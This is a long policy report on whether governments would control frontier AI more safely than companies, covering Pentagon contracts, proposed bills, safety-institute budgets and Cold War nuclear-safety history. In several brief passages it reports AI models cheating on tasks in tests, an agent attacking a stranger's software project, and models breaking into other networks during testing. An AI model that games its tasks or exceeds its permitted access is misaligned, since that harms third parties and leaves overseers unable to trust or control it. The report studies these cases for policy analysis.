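No company got more than a D for existential safety, the category that covers plans for controlling AI more capable than people. The Chinese companies were well behind the best American ones but about level with xAI and Meta, so nationality explains only part of the difference. Companies get credit for publishing their policies, so the index may understate how careful a secretive company is. The grades are also a year old.

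More recent tests of behavior show even larger gaps. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), which covers 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on its task in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. OpenAI and xAI had both accepted the Pentagon's terms, so a company's willingness to drop limits on military use doesn't predict how well its models behave. A customer that cared about technical control would look at results like these before a vendor's terms of service.

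Even the better companies have trouble monitoring their own systems. In 2026, outside auditors found gaps in how a leading developer monitored its internal AI agents.

### Bills that would bind the companies

In both disputes, "the government" meant the president and the Pentagon. Some members of Congress want stricter limits on AI companies than the companies set for themselves. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

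Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three proposals in one respect, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would add specific duties, some similar to what companies have begun to do voluntarily.

| Subject | What a company has done by choice | What a proposal would do |
|---|---|---|
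| Release | Anthropic is holding back new frontier models until its filters improve | Require government approval before the release of an advanced model (MONITOR Act) |
| Outside scrutiny | OpenAI let two outside researchers test its monitoring for three weeks | Place government evaluators inside AI companies (SAFE AI Act) |
| Speed | Anthropic delayed one training run by at least six weeks | Let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow (SAFE AI Act) |

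The main difference is that a company can change its mind about the middle column, as Anthropic did in February when it withdrew its commitments to pause.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. If a company's agent attacked a stranger's software project, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's exercise, the victim might be able to sue the developer. Like Tan's liability proposal, this would raise a company's L, but only up to what the company is worth.

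Anthropic is asking for some of these rules. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles for legislation that Amodei proposed in November. They include testing and auditing, evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people. Anthropic could adopt these limits on its own, but a law would also bind its American competitors. If all of them had to slow down, each would lose less, and a six-week delay might gain more than three days. The law wouldn't bind companies in China, the competitor that Amodei says he fears most.

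The bills are weak evidence of the government's caution because they would restrict others rather than the government itself, and Congress hasn't passed them. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Amodei's essay describes the leading companies as a few months apart, and at that pace several generations of models could come out before the measures begin. The bills do show that a government can include people who would accept much less risk than its president. Who gets the money and authority to deal with AI companies may matter more than whether the government as a whole is cautious.

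### Why these disputes recur

Amodei and Hegseth made their dispute more bitter than it had to be, but for decades the Pentagon has had trouble controlling the companies it depends on. *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) traces this history through the development of autonomous weapons in the United States. In the paper, "control" means the state's control over companies, which includes making them build what the state needs and preventing uses it doesn't want. This is closest to sovereign control and has little to do with whether people can control the machines themselves.

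Their theory starts from a trade-off between competence and control. The most competent companies are the hardest to control because they have other customers and know more than the officials who supervise them. If the state imposes strict rules or does the work itself, it gains control but loses some of that competence. Whichever arrangement it chooses leaves somebody dissatisfied, and a few years later it tries another.

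Rapid technological change makes US officials depend more on companies, and strong rivalry with other states makes them want more control. These two factors determine what the government tries next. The four combinations of fast or slow change with strong or weak rivalry match four periods of US policy.

| Technological change | Rivalry | What the state does | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | Builds up expertise jointly with companies | 1990s |
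| Strong | Moderate | Leaves companies alone, with voluntary guidelines | 2000s to mid-2010s |
| Moderate | Strong | Builds up its own expertise | Mid- to late 2010s |
| Strong | Strong | Buys from companies under strict rules, with penalties | Early 2020s |

In the second period, the Army treated Boeing almost as a partner in Future Combat Systems, a program to build networks of crewed and unmanned vehicles. The Pentagon lacked the staff and skills to oversee Boeing properly, and the Army eventually cancelled the program. In the third period, the Pentagon expanded its own research and set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, but it struggled to compete with private companies for talent. By 2023, companies were producing more than 70% of the world's foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other AI products are built on. The Pentagon had come to depend on these companies,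 and it was too worried about China to let them operate without its involvement.

Johansen and Kruck published their study in October 2025, before the dispute became public, but the dispute fits the last row of their table well. The Pentagon demanded uniform contract terms and punished the vendor that refused. Within weeks, the government ran into the problem that the theory predicts. Its agencies wanted access to Mythos and had to get it from a company that the president had told them to abandon.

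The theory fits the history less neatly than the table suggests. Johansen and Kruck count Directive 3000.09 as part of the push for central control in the third period, but the Pentagon first issued it in 2012, when it was supposedly leaving companies alone. They also rate technological change in the mid- to late 2010s as moderate, partly because the number of AI patents levelled off, although researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Because there are only four periods, all in one country, changing one or two judgments like these would noticeably weaken the pattern. Johansen and Kruck expect the trade-off to apply to other advanced democracies with strong militaries, but make no such claim about China.

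The theory explains why officials seek more control over companies, but not how they use it. Strict regulation in this sense includes both blacklisting a vendor for keeping limits on autonomous weapons and putting government evaluators inside every AI laboratory. The blacklisting raises the accepted risk, while the evaluators would probably lower it. Rivalry with China gives a government reasons for both, since officials who fear falling behind want obedient suppliers, while those who fear theft or sabotage want to inspect companies.

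Companies' ability to refuse a government depends on who else is paying them. Anthropic could turn down the Pentagon because the military was one customer among many, and Lin noted that the Pentagon could also take its business elsewhere. If a developer lost its commercial revenue and the state covered most of its costs, a chief executive who thought a model wasn't ready for autonomous weapons could still object. But refusing would probably mean closing the company, and the government would have a lot of influence over choosing a successor willing to comply.

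## What does state money for AI pay for, and on what conditions?

In 2025 and 2026, private customers and investors still paid for most frontier AI. States paid for a small part, mostly as customers and minority investors, and few of the conditions they attached concerned loss of control.

### How much states pay

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). Each is capped at $200 million, so the four are worth at most $800 million in total. OpenAI alone had announced a $40 billion funding round that spring, 50 times as much.

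The US government as a whole spends more than this, but still little by the industry's standards. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) examines 1,743 federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mention AI. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion to these contracts, or about $2.9 billion a year. The contracts could eventually be worth $91.8 billion, with the Defense Department accounting for 98.9% of that. The paper also cites a forecast that the world will spend $2.52 trillion on AI in 2026. Even the full $91.8 billion, spread over several years, is less than 4% of that.

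These figures are only a rough measure of state funding for frontier developers. Large, established vendors hold most of the contract value, and many of them build products on other companies' models. A search for "AI" in contract descriptions also misses secret contracts and any that officials described in other terms.

Budget requests can make state funding look much larger than it is. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its drone and autonomy group, DAWG, about 240 times the $225.9 million the group had received the year before. But most of the money depended on a reconciliation bill, a special budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority (Breaking Defense, 2026). Beinart's *Coons* (2026) reports that the top Democrat on the Senate's defense spending subcommittee said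 in November that Congress was out of time to pass one. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* summarizes a bill, not yet enacted, that includes an additional $3 billion for the group, much of it for drones rather than frontier models.

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is the US government's main attempt to use AI for science. IFP, a Washington think tank, finds that most of its funding comes from the Energy Department's ordinary research budget. A 2025 law added $150 million for civilian science and $115 million for the agency that maintains nuclear weapons. FedScoop reports that the department announced $320 million in investments in December 2025 and then invited researchers to compete for another $293 million. For 2027, the administration requested $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office that would set up AI supercomputers. The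 House's spending bill did not fund the office, according to the House Science Committee.

In July 2026 the U.S. government also pledged $5 billion for AI in the research it supports, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). Total federal funding for science was due to fall in 2027, so some of the money for AI may come at the expense of other research. Most of the $5 billion would pay for computers and scientific projects, and wouldn't replace companies' investment in general-purpose models.

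China's government invests more directly. In January 2025, state investors set up a national AI fund with about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion. Two months later, officials announced a venture fund meant to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan over 20 years for AI and other advanced technologies. That is about 50 billion yuan a year, much of it from local governments and private investors. Alibaba, a private company, had just promised to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years, or about 127 billion a year. Chinese cities, state banks and state-owned telecom companies also pay for data centers. Nobody has published a reliable total, so the state's share could be much larger than the two funds suggest.

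The Gulf states mostly buy shares. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, has invested in OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic listed the Qatar Investment Authority among the investors in its $13 billion funding round of September 2025. The companies haven't published the size of these stakes, but each fund was one of many investors.

Frontier AI funded mainly by states is therefore still a projection, at least in the United States. It would also be expensive. The Senate committee's defense bill comes to nearly $1.1 trillion, and the world is expected to spend more than twice that on AI in 2026. Governments wouldn't have to replace all of that spending, which covers every kind of AI product and service, but they would probably fund fewer developers than investors do now.

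### What the contracts require

One condition in the Pentagon's contracts comes close to addressing loss of control. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. All four companies agreed to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they predict what dangers their next models might bring. According to the contracts, this will help the Pentagon avoid "strategic surprise" and reduce the risks.

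Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess their own products, and would prefer independent assessments. This is a good point, because a vendor that forecasts a serious danger may lose a sale. She also thinks the companies' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and dwelt on speculative "existential" risks. That is harder to accept, since she herself cites AI models that broke into other companies' networks during testing, and those incidents make loss of control less speculative. Even an alarming forecast would only inform officials, who could still deploy the model.

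OpenAI's contract may go further. On February 27, 2026, the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI signed an amendment with a section called "System Oversight". The government redacted the entire section before releasing the amendment. It might let someone monitor the model and shut it down, or it might only deal with paperwork. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for their contracts for classified networks, where one would be most likely to appear.

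The amendment also lets OpenAI place its engineers in military units, including combat commands. One problem that came up in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was that a developer can't correct a model it can't observe. Engineers on site could partly solve this, because they might notice an agent misbehaving long before anyone at headquarters did. But their job is to help the military use the model, and the known text doesn't give them authority to stop it.

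Most of the other known terms concern access and secrecy. The companies give the Pentagon their best language models and brief officials on future ones. In return, they may receive test data, briefings on military missions and the department's plans for AI. As the projects grew, the two sides added products to the contracts, and the government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The Intercept could therefore learn that the Pentagon was buying something new, but not what safeguards it needed.

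Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the Pentagon wanted a model with "minimal refusal rates". The Pentagon and OpenAI both say this was in a draft and that the final contract contains no such provision. OpenAI also says the signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

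Training a model to refuse less wouldn't stop it from doing things nobody asked for, and it would remove a safeguard against a reckless or disloyal officer.

The president's June memorandum applies to national security agencies' AI more generally. The White House's *Fact Sheet* emphasizes bringing in models from several vendors, and says the previous policy made agencies dependent on a single one. By then, the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks. The motive was mostly sovereign control, but having several vendors could also help prevent loss of control. An officer who suspects a model is misbehaving will switch it off sooner if another one can take over its work. This is only true if the models don't share the fault and the agency has practised switching between them.

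Outside the military, a proposed purchasing clause would ban foreign AI systems from federal contracts and stop vendors from training AI on government data, according to the consultancy Winvale. These conditions concern nationality and secrecy, and the order that set up the Genesis Mission similarly covers classification, cybersecurity and who may use the government's data.

### What investors require

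Investors, like customers, could demand safety tests before paying. But no Chinese or Gulf state fund is publicly known to have made an investment conditional on tests for loss of control or an ability to shut a system down.

In China, local government funds have traditionally required recipients to invest part of the money locally, although Beijing began to discourage this in January 2025. State investors can also influence content. In 2021, a fund backed partly by China's internet regulator acquired 1% of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and reportedly received one of the subsidiary's three board seats. A director in that position could ask how the company tests its AI agents, but one appointed to watch for forbidden content may never do so, and the regulator was mainly interested in what people saw on ByteDance's apps.

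Gulf investors seem more interested in where companies build. OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to help develop a huge data center complex in Abu Dhabi. In a staff memo that *Wired* published two months later, Dario Amodei worried that it might be hard to get the largest sums from the Gulf without agreeing to other things its governments wanted, such as data centers in the region. Location matters for loss of control because whoever controls the building can cut the power. If a model misbehaved in Abu Dhabi, a developer in California might need the host government's help to stop it, and that government might have reasons to keep it running.

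Governments have made their AI funding conditional on faster access, secrecy, local investment and politically acceptable output, all of which serve aims they already had. Testing for loss of control would be a new demand, and it might delay the product they are paying for.

### The safety institutes

The clearest public spending on keeping control of AI is Britain's. The UK AI Security Institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff and has had a budget of about £66 million a year. That budget also pays for work on other dangers, such as criminals' use of AI, so Britain spends less than this on loss of control.

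The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funds research aimed at AI systems that "remain under human control at every step", according to its official grant notice, *The Alignment Project*. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, and researchers can also get computing power and expert advice. By February 2026 the project had more than £27 million and was supporting 60 research projects in eight countries, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026).

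British taxpayers provide only part of this. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the total, and the other funders include Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, charities and Canada's AI safety institute. The institute also has a £5 million Challenge Fund that offers grants of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. That fund covers misuse of AI and protecting critical systems from failure, so at most some of it goes to research on control.

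The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and by November 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Congress gave it $10 million for 2026, out of $55 million for AI research at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). IFP also counts part of a government loan and estimates the year's total at about $15 million.

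IFP estimates that the center needs $26 million a year to do its assigned work at a basic level and $84 million to do it well. IFP wants a stronger center, so its estimates may be high, but the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also told Congress that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reports. A bill to establish the center in law would give it $20 million a year, which is less than IFP's minimum.

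More money might not give the center more influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department blocked two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. The center had apparently tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer thinks the tests had little effect on the decision, which it attributes to a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The episode shows that a government can take a frontier model off the market without owning or funding its developer. But if officials can do this without relying on tests, they might also leave a dangerous model running because its developer has powerful allies.

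The center's independence is also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls the center "tiny" and says it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. It may still warn officials privately, but outsiders can no longer check its methods, and other governments and companies can't learn from its results.

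China's equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), works very differently. It launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the first detailed account of it. CnAISDA is a network of universities, state-backed laboratories and research groups under the industry ministry. Its listed address and phone number are at Tsinghua University. Its English name puts safety before development, and its Chinese name reverses the order.

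CnAISDA's main job is to represent China in international discussions. It also advises the government, but Singer and colleagues found little sign that it would test models itself. Some of its members, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, do test models. They check for problems ranging from harm to China's image to helping someone make dangerous chemicals, and the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. CnAISDA has no known budget, and a budget would reveal little because the members pay for their own research.

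Some of the network's leading experts seem worried about catastrophe. Singer and colleagues think the government backs them mainly because it wants a place in global discussions. A network also lets the government avoid putting one institution in charge, which gives the Party flexibility but leaves nobody clearly responsible for stopping a dangerous model. Still, the network gives worried scientists a better chance to persuade the leadership, and Singer and colleagues see signs in a speech by Xi that this may be happening.

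### Control research and purchasing

The United States is the only one of these countries with usable public figures for both safety research and AI purchases. The government gave CAISI, its main testing center, $15 million, which equals about 0.5% of the roughly $2.88 billion a year that agencies committed to AI contracts. The table shows how much this percentage depends on what counts as control research.

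| Spending counted as control research | Amount | As a share of AI contracts | Contract dollars per research dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's funds in 2026 | $15 million | 0.5% | 192 |
| All of NIST's AI research and measurement | $55 million | 1.9% | 52 |
| CAISI with the larger budget IFP proposes | $84 million | 2.9% | 34 |

Even the first row probably overstates government spending on loss of control, since CAISI also works on standards and hacking risks. Contract spending has been growing fast, so the current yearly figure is likely to be higher than the average since 2023.

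The main reason this share might be too low is that it omits some research. Other agencies fund academic work on making AI safe, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funds research on reliable AI. But the Pentagon has not published a total for research on controllability, and the president's memorandum that made such research a priority included no budget for it. The share would reach 10% only if the government were spending another $273 million a year on control research not counted here. A department with secret budgets could be spending that much, but there is no public evidence that it is.

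A small share doesn't prove the government is careless, because a good test costs far less than the systems it can be used on, and agencies also benefit from developers' tests. But IFP's estimates suggest that the center can't afford the work officials have already assigned to it, and fixing this would take a tiny sum by Pentagon standards. The $3 billion the Senate committee wants to add for drones would fund the larger version of the center for more than 35 years.

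### What companies spend

Nobody can say with confidence whether companies spend a larger share of their AI budgets on control than governments do, because no leading developer publishes a full safety budget. The total would also be hard to define. Training a model to follow instructions makes it easier both to control and to sell, so a company could count the whole cost as safety research or none of it.

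Companies probably spend more in absolute terms. A developer with 100 safety researchers who each cost $1 million a year, including computing, would spend $100 million, almost seven times CAISI's funds. These figures are illustrative but modest for companies that raise tens of billions. Research budgets also leave out some costs of caution, such as the cost of delaying a training run.

Companies' promises of spending are less reliable than public budgets. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the computing power. A public institute's budget is at least recorded in a law or a set of accounts, where legislators and journalists can notice a cut.

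If commercial returns disappeared, developers would probably cut safety spending along with the rest of their budgets. The British grants would shrink too, since OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic all contribute to them. A government that took over paying for frontier AI would have to replace the companies' spending on safety research as well as on chips, and current budgets leave it far better prepared to pay for the chips than for the research.

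## Have governments run other dangerous technologies more safely than companies?

Governments have little experience building frontier AI, but for decades they have run nuclear arsenals, biological weapons plants, power stations and water systems. Nuclear weapons are the best test of the idea that states will be careful because they value control, since no government wants one of its warheads to explode by accident or a rogue officer to fire one.

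The political scientist Kenneth Waltz concluded that new nuclear states would look after their weapons because they had "every incentive" to. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a debate with Waltz, Sagan replies that the weapons are handled by large organizations, whose members also care about budgets, promotions and avoiding blame. If Sagan is right, a ruler's fear of losing control may have little effect on what happens at a missile base.

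### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always work when a legitimate leader orders its use, and must never explode otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never dilemma", because measures that help with one requirement often harm the other. For example, a missile that a crew can launch in seconds is also easier to launch by mistake. Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes a passage in which Sagan writes that politicians had in effect asked the military to do the impossible.

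Late in 1960, Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory visited a West German airbase where German fighter-bombers carried American nuclear bombs. Agnew asked the young American soldier guarding them what he would do if the pilots tried to take off without permission. The soldier wasn't sure, so Agnew advised him to shoot at the bombs. The story comes from a film by Sandia, another US nuclear weapons laboratory. The National Security Archive (2014), a research group that publishes declassified documents, obtained it from the Department of Energy.

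Sandia's engineers came up with a better solution, the permissive action link. Sandia's *Always/Never* explains that this coded lock stops an unauthorized person who gets hold of a weapon from using it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they considered readiness more important. President Kennedy overruled them and, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962), decided to buy locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them.

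That decision didn't cover the Minuteman missiles in the United States. Blair (2015), a former Minuteman launch officer, recalls that until 1977 the eight-digit code that unlocked them was 00000000, and that every crew knew it. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman, but its own manuals support Blair's account. The 1973 manual gives eight zeros as the normal setting, and the launch checklist has no step for entering anything else. The 1978 manual adds a step in which the crew enters a code sent with the launch order.

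The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and missiles, put a real lock on Minuteman missiles about 15 years after the United States first deployed them, because it wanted to save money on staff. It planned to employ fewer crews, who would be on duty more often and need to nap. But the main safeguard against an unauthorized launch was that two officers watched each other, which they couldn't do if one was asleep.

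The military also put "always" first when it chose explosives. In the 1980s, safety experts wanted the Navy to use a less sensitive explosive in its new W-88 warhead, so that an accident would be less likely to scatter plutonium or set off the warhead. The Navy refused because the safer explosive was heavier and would have meant a shorter range or fewer warheads on each missile. The Navy tightened its handling procedures instead.

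### Near-accidents

*The Limits of Safety* (Sagan, 1993) uses formerly classified archives to show how close the US nuclear arsenal came to disaster. It builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to intervene. Nuclear forces have both because they are enormous and have to retaliate within minutes.

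Sagan adds politics to the theory. After an accident, leaders have a strong incentive to blame the operators, because firing someone is easier than changing a dangerous procedure. Operators know this, so they avoid reporting problems.

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of the 10 test missiles at a base in California, then fired the tenth across the Pacific in a previously scheduled test. Nobody in charge seems to have considered that the Soviets might mistake it for an attack. On October 28, a radar operator loaded a training tape, and the air defense command was told that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. Officers realized the mistake only when no explosion occurred there.

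At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers rigged their missiles so they could launch them without orders. When investigators arrived after the crisis, someone altered the evidence so senior commanders would not find out. Sagan reports that the military did not change the relevant procedures after any of these incidents and repeated many of the same risky operations during a nuclear alert in 1973.

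Extra safety measures sometimes created new dangers. The US Strategic Air Command (SAC) feared that if it lost contact with its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, it wouldn't know whether the Soviets had destroyed the radar or a cable had failed, so it kept a B-52 circling above the base to check. But the bomber carried nuclear weapons, and nobody in the Pentagon or SAC headquarters had imagined that it might crash. If a crash had set off a bomb, the explosion would have looked like proof of a Soviet attack. A B-52 did crash at Thule in January 1968, without a nuclear explosion.

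*Mad Fiction* (Blair, 2014) reviews a history of nuclear accidents by the journalist Eric Schlosser. Schlosser obtained a document showing that at least 1,200 US nuclear weapons were involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968, including 32 serious accidents. Most of the incidents were presumably minor, and a long list can even be a good sign if it means people are reporting problems. The Air Force logged nearly 1,500 nuclear incidents between 2009 and 2013, ranging from broken equipment to deliberate violations of safety rules.

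None of these accidents caused a nuclear explosion, which is a success for the state. Sagan concedes that the military did its job "with more success than we should have reasonably expected". Blair gives much of the credit to safety engineers and the people who handled the weapons. Some of these engineers had to fight officials for years. In 1974, Sandia's Robert Peurifoy showed officials circuit boards that had burned in nuclear weapons accidents, and warned that a fire could arm a bomb. A senior Pentagon official replied, "It's our stockpile. We think it's safe." The briefing didn't affect the weapons in service until several years later.

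No company has run a nuclear arsenal, so nobody can say whether one would have done worse. But the US record counts against Waltz's assumption. The US government had strong reasons to want control of its weapons, yet for decades it accepted risks that its own engineers knew how to reduce.

### The Soviet dead hand

Both superpowers feared that an enemy first strike would kill their leaders before anyone could order a response. American presidents therefore authorized some generals and admirals to launch nuclear weapons if they lost contact with Washington. Blair writes that the Soviets rejected this solution because it was unacceptable in a political culture where all authority came from the top. They instead built a machine called Perimeter, or the "dead hand".

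According to Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, an extract from a book on AI, Perimeter stayed dormant as long as it had contact with the Soviet General Staff. If it lost contact during an apparent nuclear attack, the system would bypass the normal chain of command and leave the launch decision to a junior officer in a bunker. *The dead hand* (2009) discusses declassified interviews in which former Soviet officials say the system may have been able to launch without any human decision. Some also doubt that the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

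Perimeter weakens the argument that authoritarian rulers will refuse dangerous machines. The Soviet leaders distrusted people, which made them more willing to rely on a machine that would carry out its designers' instructions and had no political ambitions. They seem to have feared disloyal generals and an American first strike more than they feared a malfunction.

A more charitable explanation comes from two people who worked on Perimeter, quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, who say it was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. Leaders who saw missiles on radar might fire at once for fear of losing the chance. If they knew that retaliation was certain, they could wait to find out whether the warning was false. If that worked, Perimeter may have lowered the risk of accidental war in some crises while adding the risk of a malfunction.

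Perimeter, the Soviet system for nuclear retaliation, followed a few fixed rules and, by most accounts, still needed a person to complete a launch. A frontier AI agent with the same authority would not be bound by a few fixed rules or need a person to complete a launch, so the 2024 US-Chinese understanding on human control of nuclear launches is worth having.

### Igniting the atmosphere

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the clearest case of a state project that had to judge a risk to the whole world. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If fusion released energy faster than the hot gas lost it, the reaction would spread and burn the atmosphere.

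Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, calculated that this was extremely unlikely. Teller and two colleagues later did a fuller analysis and concluded that the gas would always lose energy faster than fusion could supply it. But they finished their report in 1946, a year after the first test. They also recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and the experimental evidence behind it was weak.

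It is unclear what risk of igniting the atmosphere the Manhattan Project would have accepted. The limit of about three in a million that people attribute to Arthur Compton comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him, not from a wartime document. Hans Bethe later denied that there had been any real probability of ignition, because he thought the physics ruled it out. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the figure as an official safety standard.

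The physicists took the danger seriously and turned out to be right. But they all worked for the project, secrecy prevented outsiders from checking their work, and even good physicists can overlook a reaction. In 1954 a hydrogen bomb from the same laboratory exploded with about two and a half times the force predicted, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute little.

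*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later thought mistaken beliefs about German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious. Germany had surrendered two months before the first test, so the original reason for accepting the risk was gone, but the United States was still at war with Japan and the project had become hard to stop. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left on grounds of conscience after learning that Germany had no serious bomb program.

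### How secrecy causes accidents

Secrecy made many of these problems worse because it leaves fewer people able to notice a mistake, even inside a program. Blair writes that the engineers responsible for US weapons safety and the people who handled the weapons often lacked information they needed to make the weapons safer.

Secrecy also lets subordinates hide mistakes from their superiors. According to Blair, presidents and defense secretaries often didn't know how many dangers there were or how serious they were. The war plans were just as obscure to them. *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards* describes planners in the 1950s who had a lot of autonomy, ignored many known effects of nuclear weapons, and had no war objectives they could use to work out how much destruction was enough.

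A similar thing can happen in research. *Secret Innovation* compares open and secret government institutions. In an open one, researchers can't test a controversial idea without their manager knowing, and the manager will usually refuse because they don't want to be responsible for it. In a secret one, researchers can gather evidence that the idea works before asking for approval. This is good for innovation, but a team in a secret AI project might try a dangerous training method before anyone with authority hears of it.

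The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city now called Yekaterinburg, is the worst known example of what secrecy can hide from the public. In early April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory there and drifted over the southern part of the city, killing at least 66 people. According to Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet bioweapons program who later defected, workers had removed a clogged air filter and the next shift started the machinery without replacing it. Alibek wasn't there, so his account is secondhand.

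Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. The Soviet Union had joined a treaty banning biological weapons, so admitting the leak would have exposed an illegal program. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the local Party chief in 1979, acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible. Two years later, a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson published a map of where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and animals had died farther along the same line.

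A private laboratory might have made the same mistake with the filter, and its managers might have lied about it too. But they could not have ordered the secret police to take the hospital's files, and they could not easily have kept their victims out of court for 13 years.

Democracies can also use secrecy to avoid liability. After a US Air Force bomber crashed in 1948 while testing secret equipment, the widows of three civilians on board sued the government. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, citing security, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 1953. When the report became public decades later, it contained little about the secret equipment but did describe poor maintenance. A government that can withhold such reports has less reason to fear being held liable for its mistakes.

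The best argument for secrecy is that it keeps dangerous technology from people who would use it carelessly. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights. A stolen model could end up with a less careful owner, who might remove its safeguards. Secrecy may also help by keeping rivals from knowing how close the race is, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race.

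Blair's own review includes an example of useful secrecy. In the 1990s, a classified Pentagon investigation found that hackers could have seized a radio transmitter that sent launch orders to submarines. The Navy changed its procedures so that crews would no longer immediately obey an unexpected launch order. Publishing the flaw before that change might have helped someone exploit it.

But this argument is a much stronger reason to keep designs and unfixed flaws secret than to keep accidents secret. An AI project could hide its weights and training methods while giving a full record of its incidents to auditors with security clearances, and a shorter one to the public. Secrecy also protects designs less well than officials tend to hope. Soviet spies, including the Los Alamos physicist Klaus Fuchs, learned about the Manhattan Project's work while most of Congress was kept unaware of it.

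### Public and private operators

Individual disasters can't show whether governments are safer than companies, since both have caused terrible ones. The Soviet state ran the Chernobyl reactor, which exploded in 1986. An American company, Union Carbide, was the main owner of the pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, where a gas leak killed thousands of people in 1984. A fair comparison needs many similar government and company facilities that follow the same rules.

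David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro studied how publicly owned facilities compared with similar private ones under US environmental law (Teodoro and Konisky, *Environmental Regulation*, 2015). Their study appeared online in 2015 and in print in 2016. It covered more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and more than 4,200 water utilities from 2010 to 2013, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

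| Type of facility | Outcome | Public compared with private |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals | Breaking clean air rules | 9% more likely |
| Power plants and hospitals | High-priority violations | 20% more likely |
| Power plants and hospitals | A fine after a violation | 20% less likely |
| Water utilities | Violations of health standards | 14% more |
| Water utilities | Violations of monitoring rules | 29% more likely |
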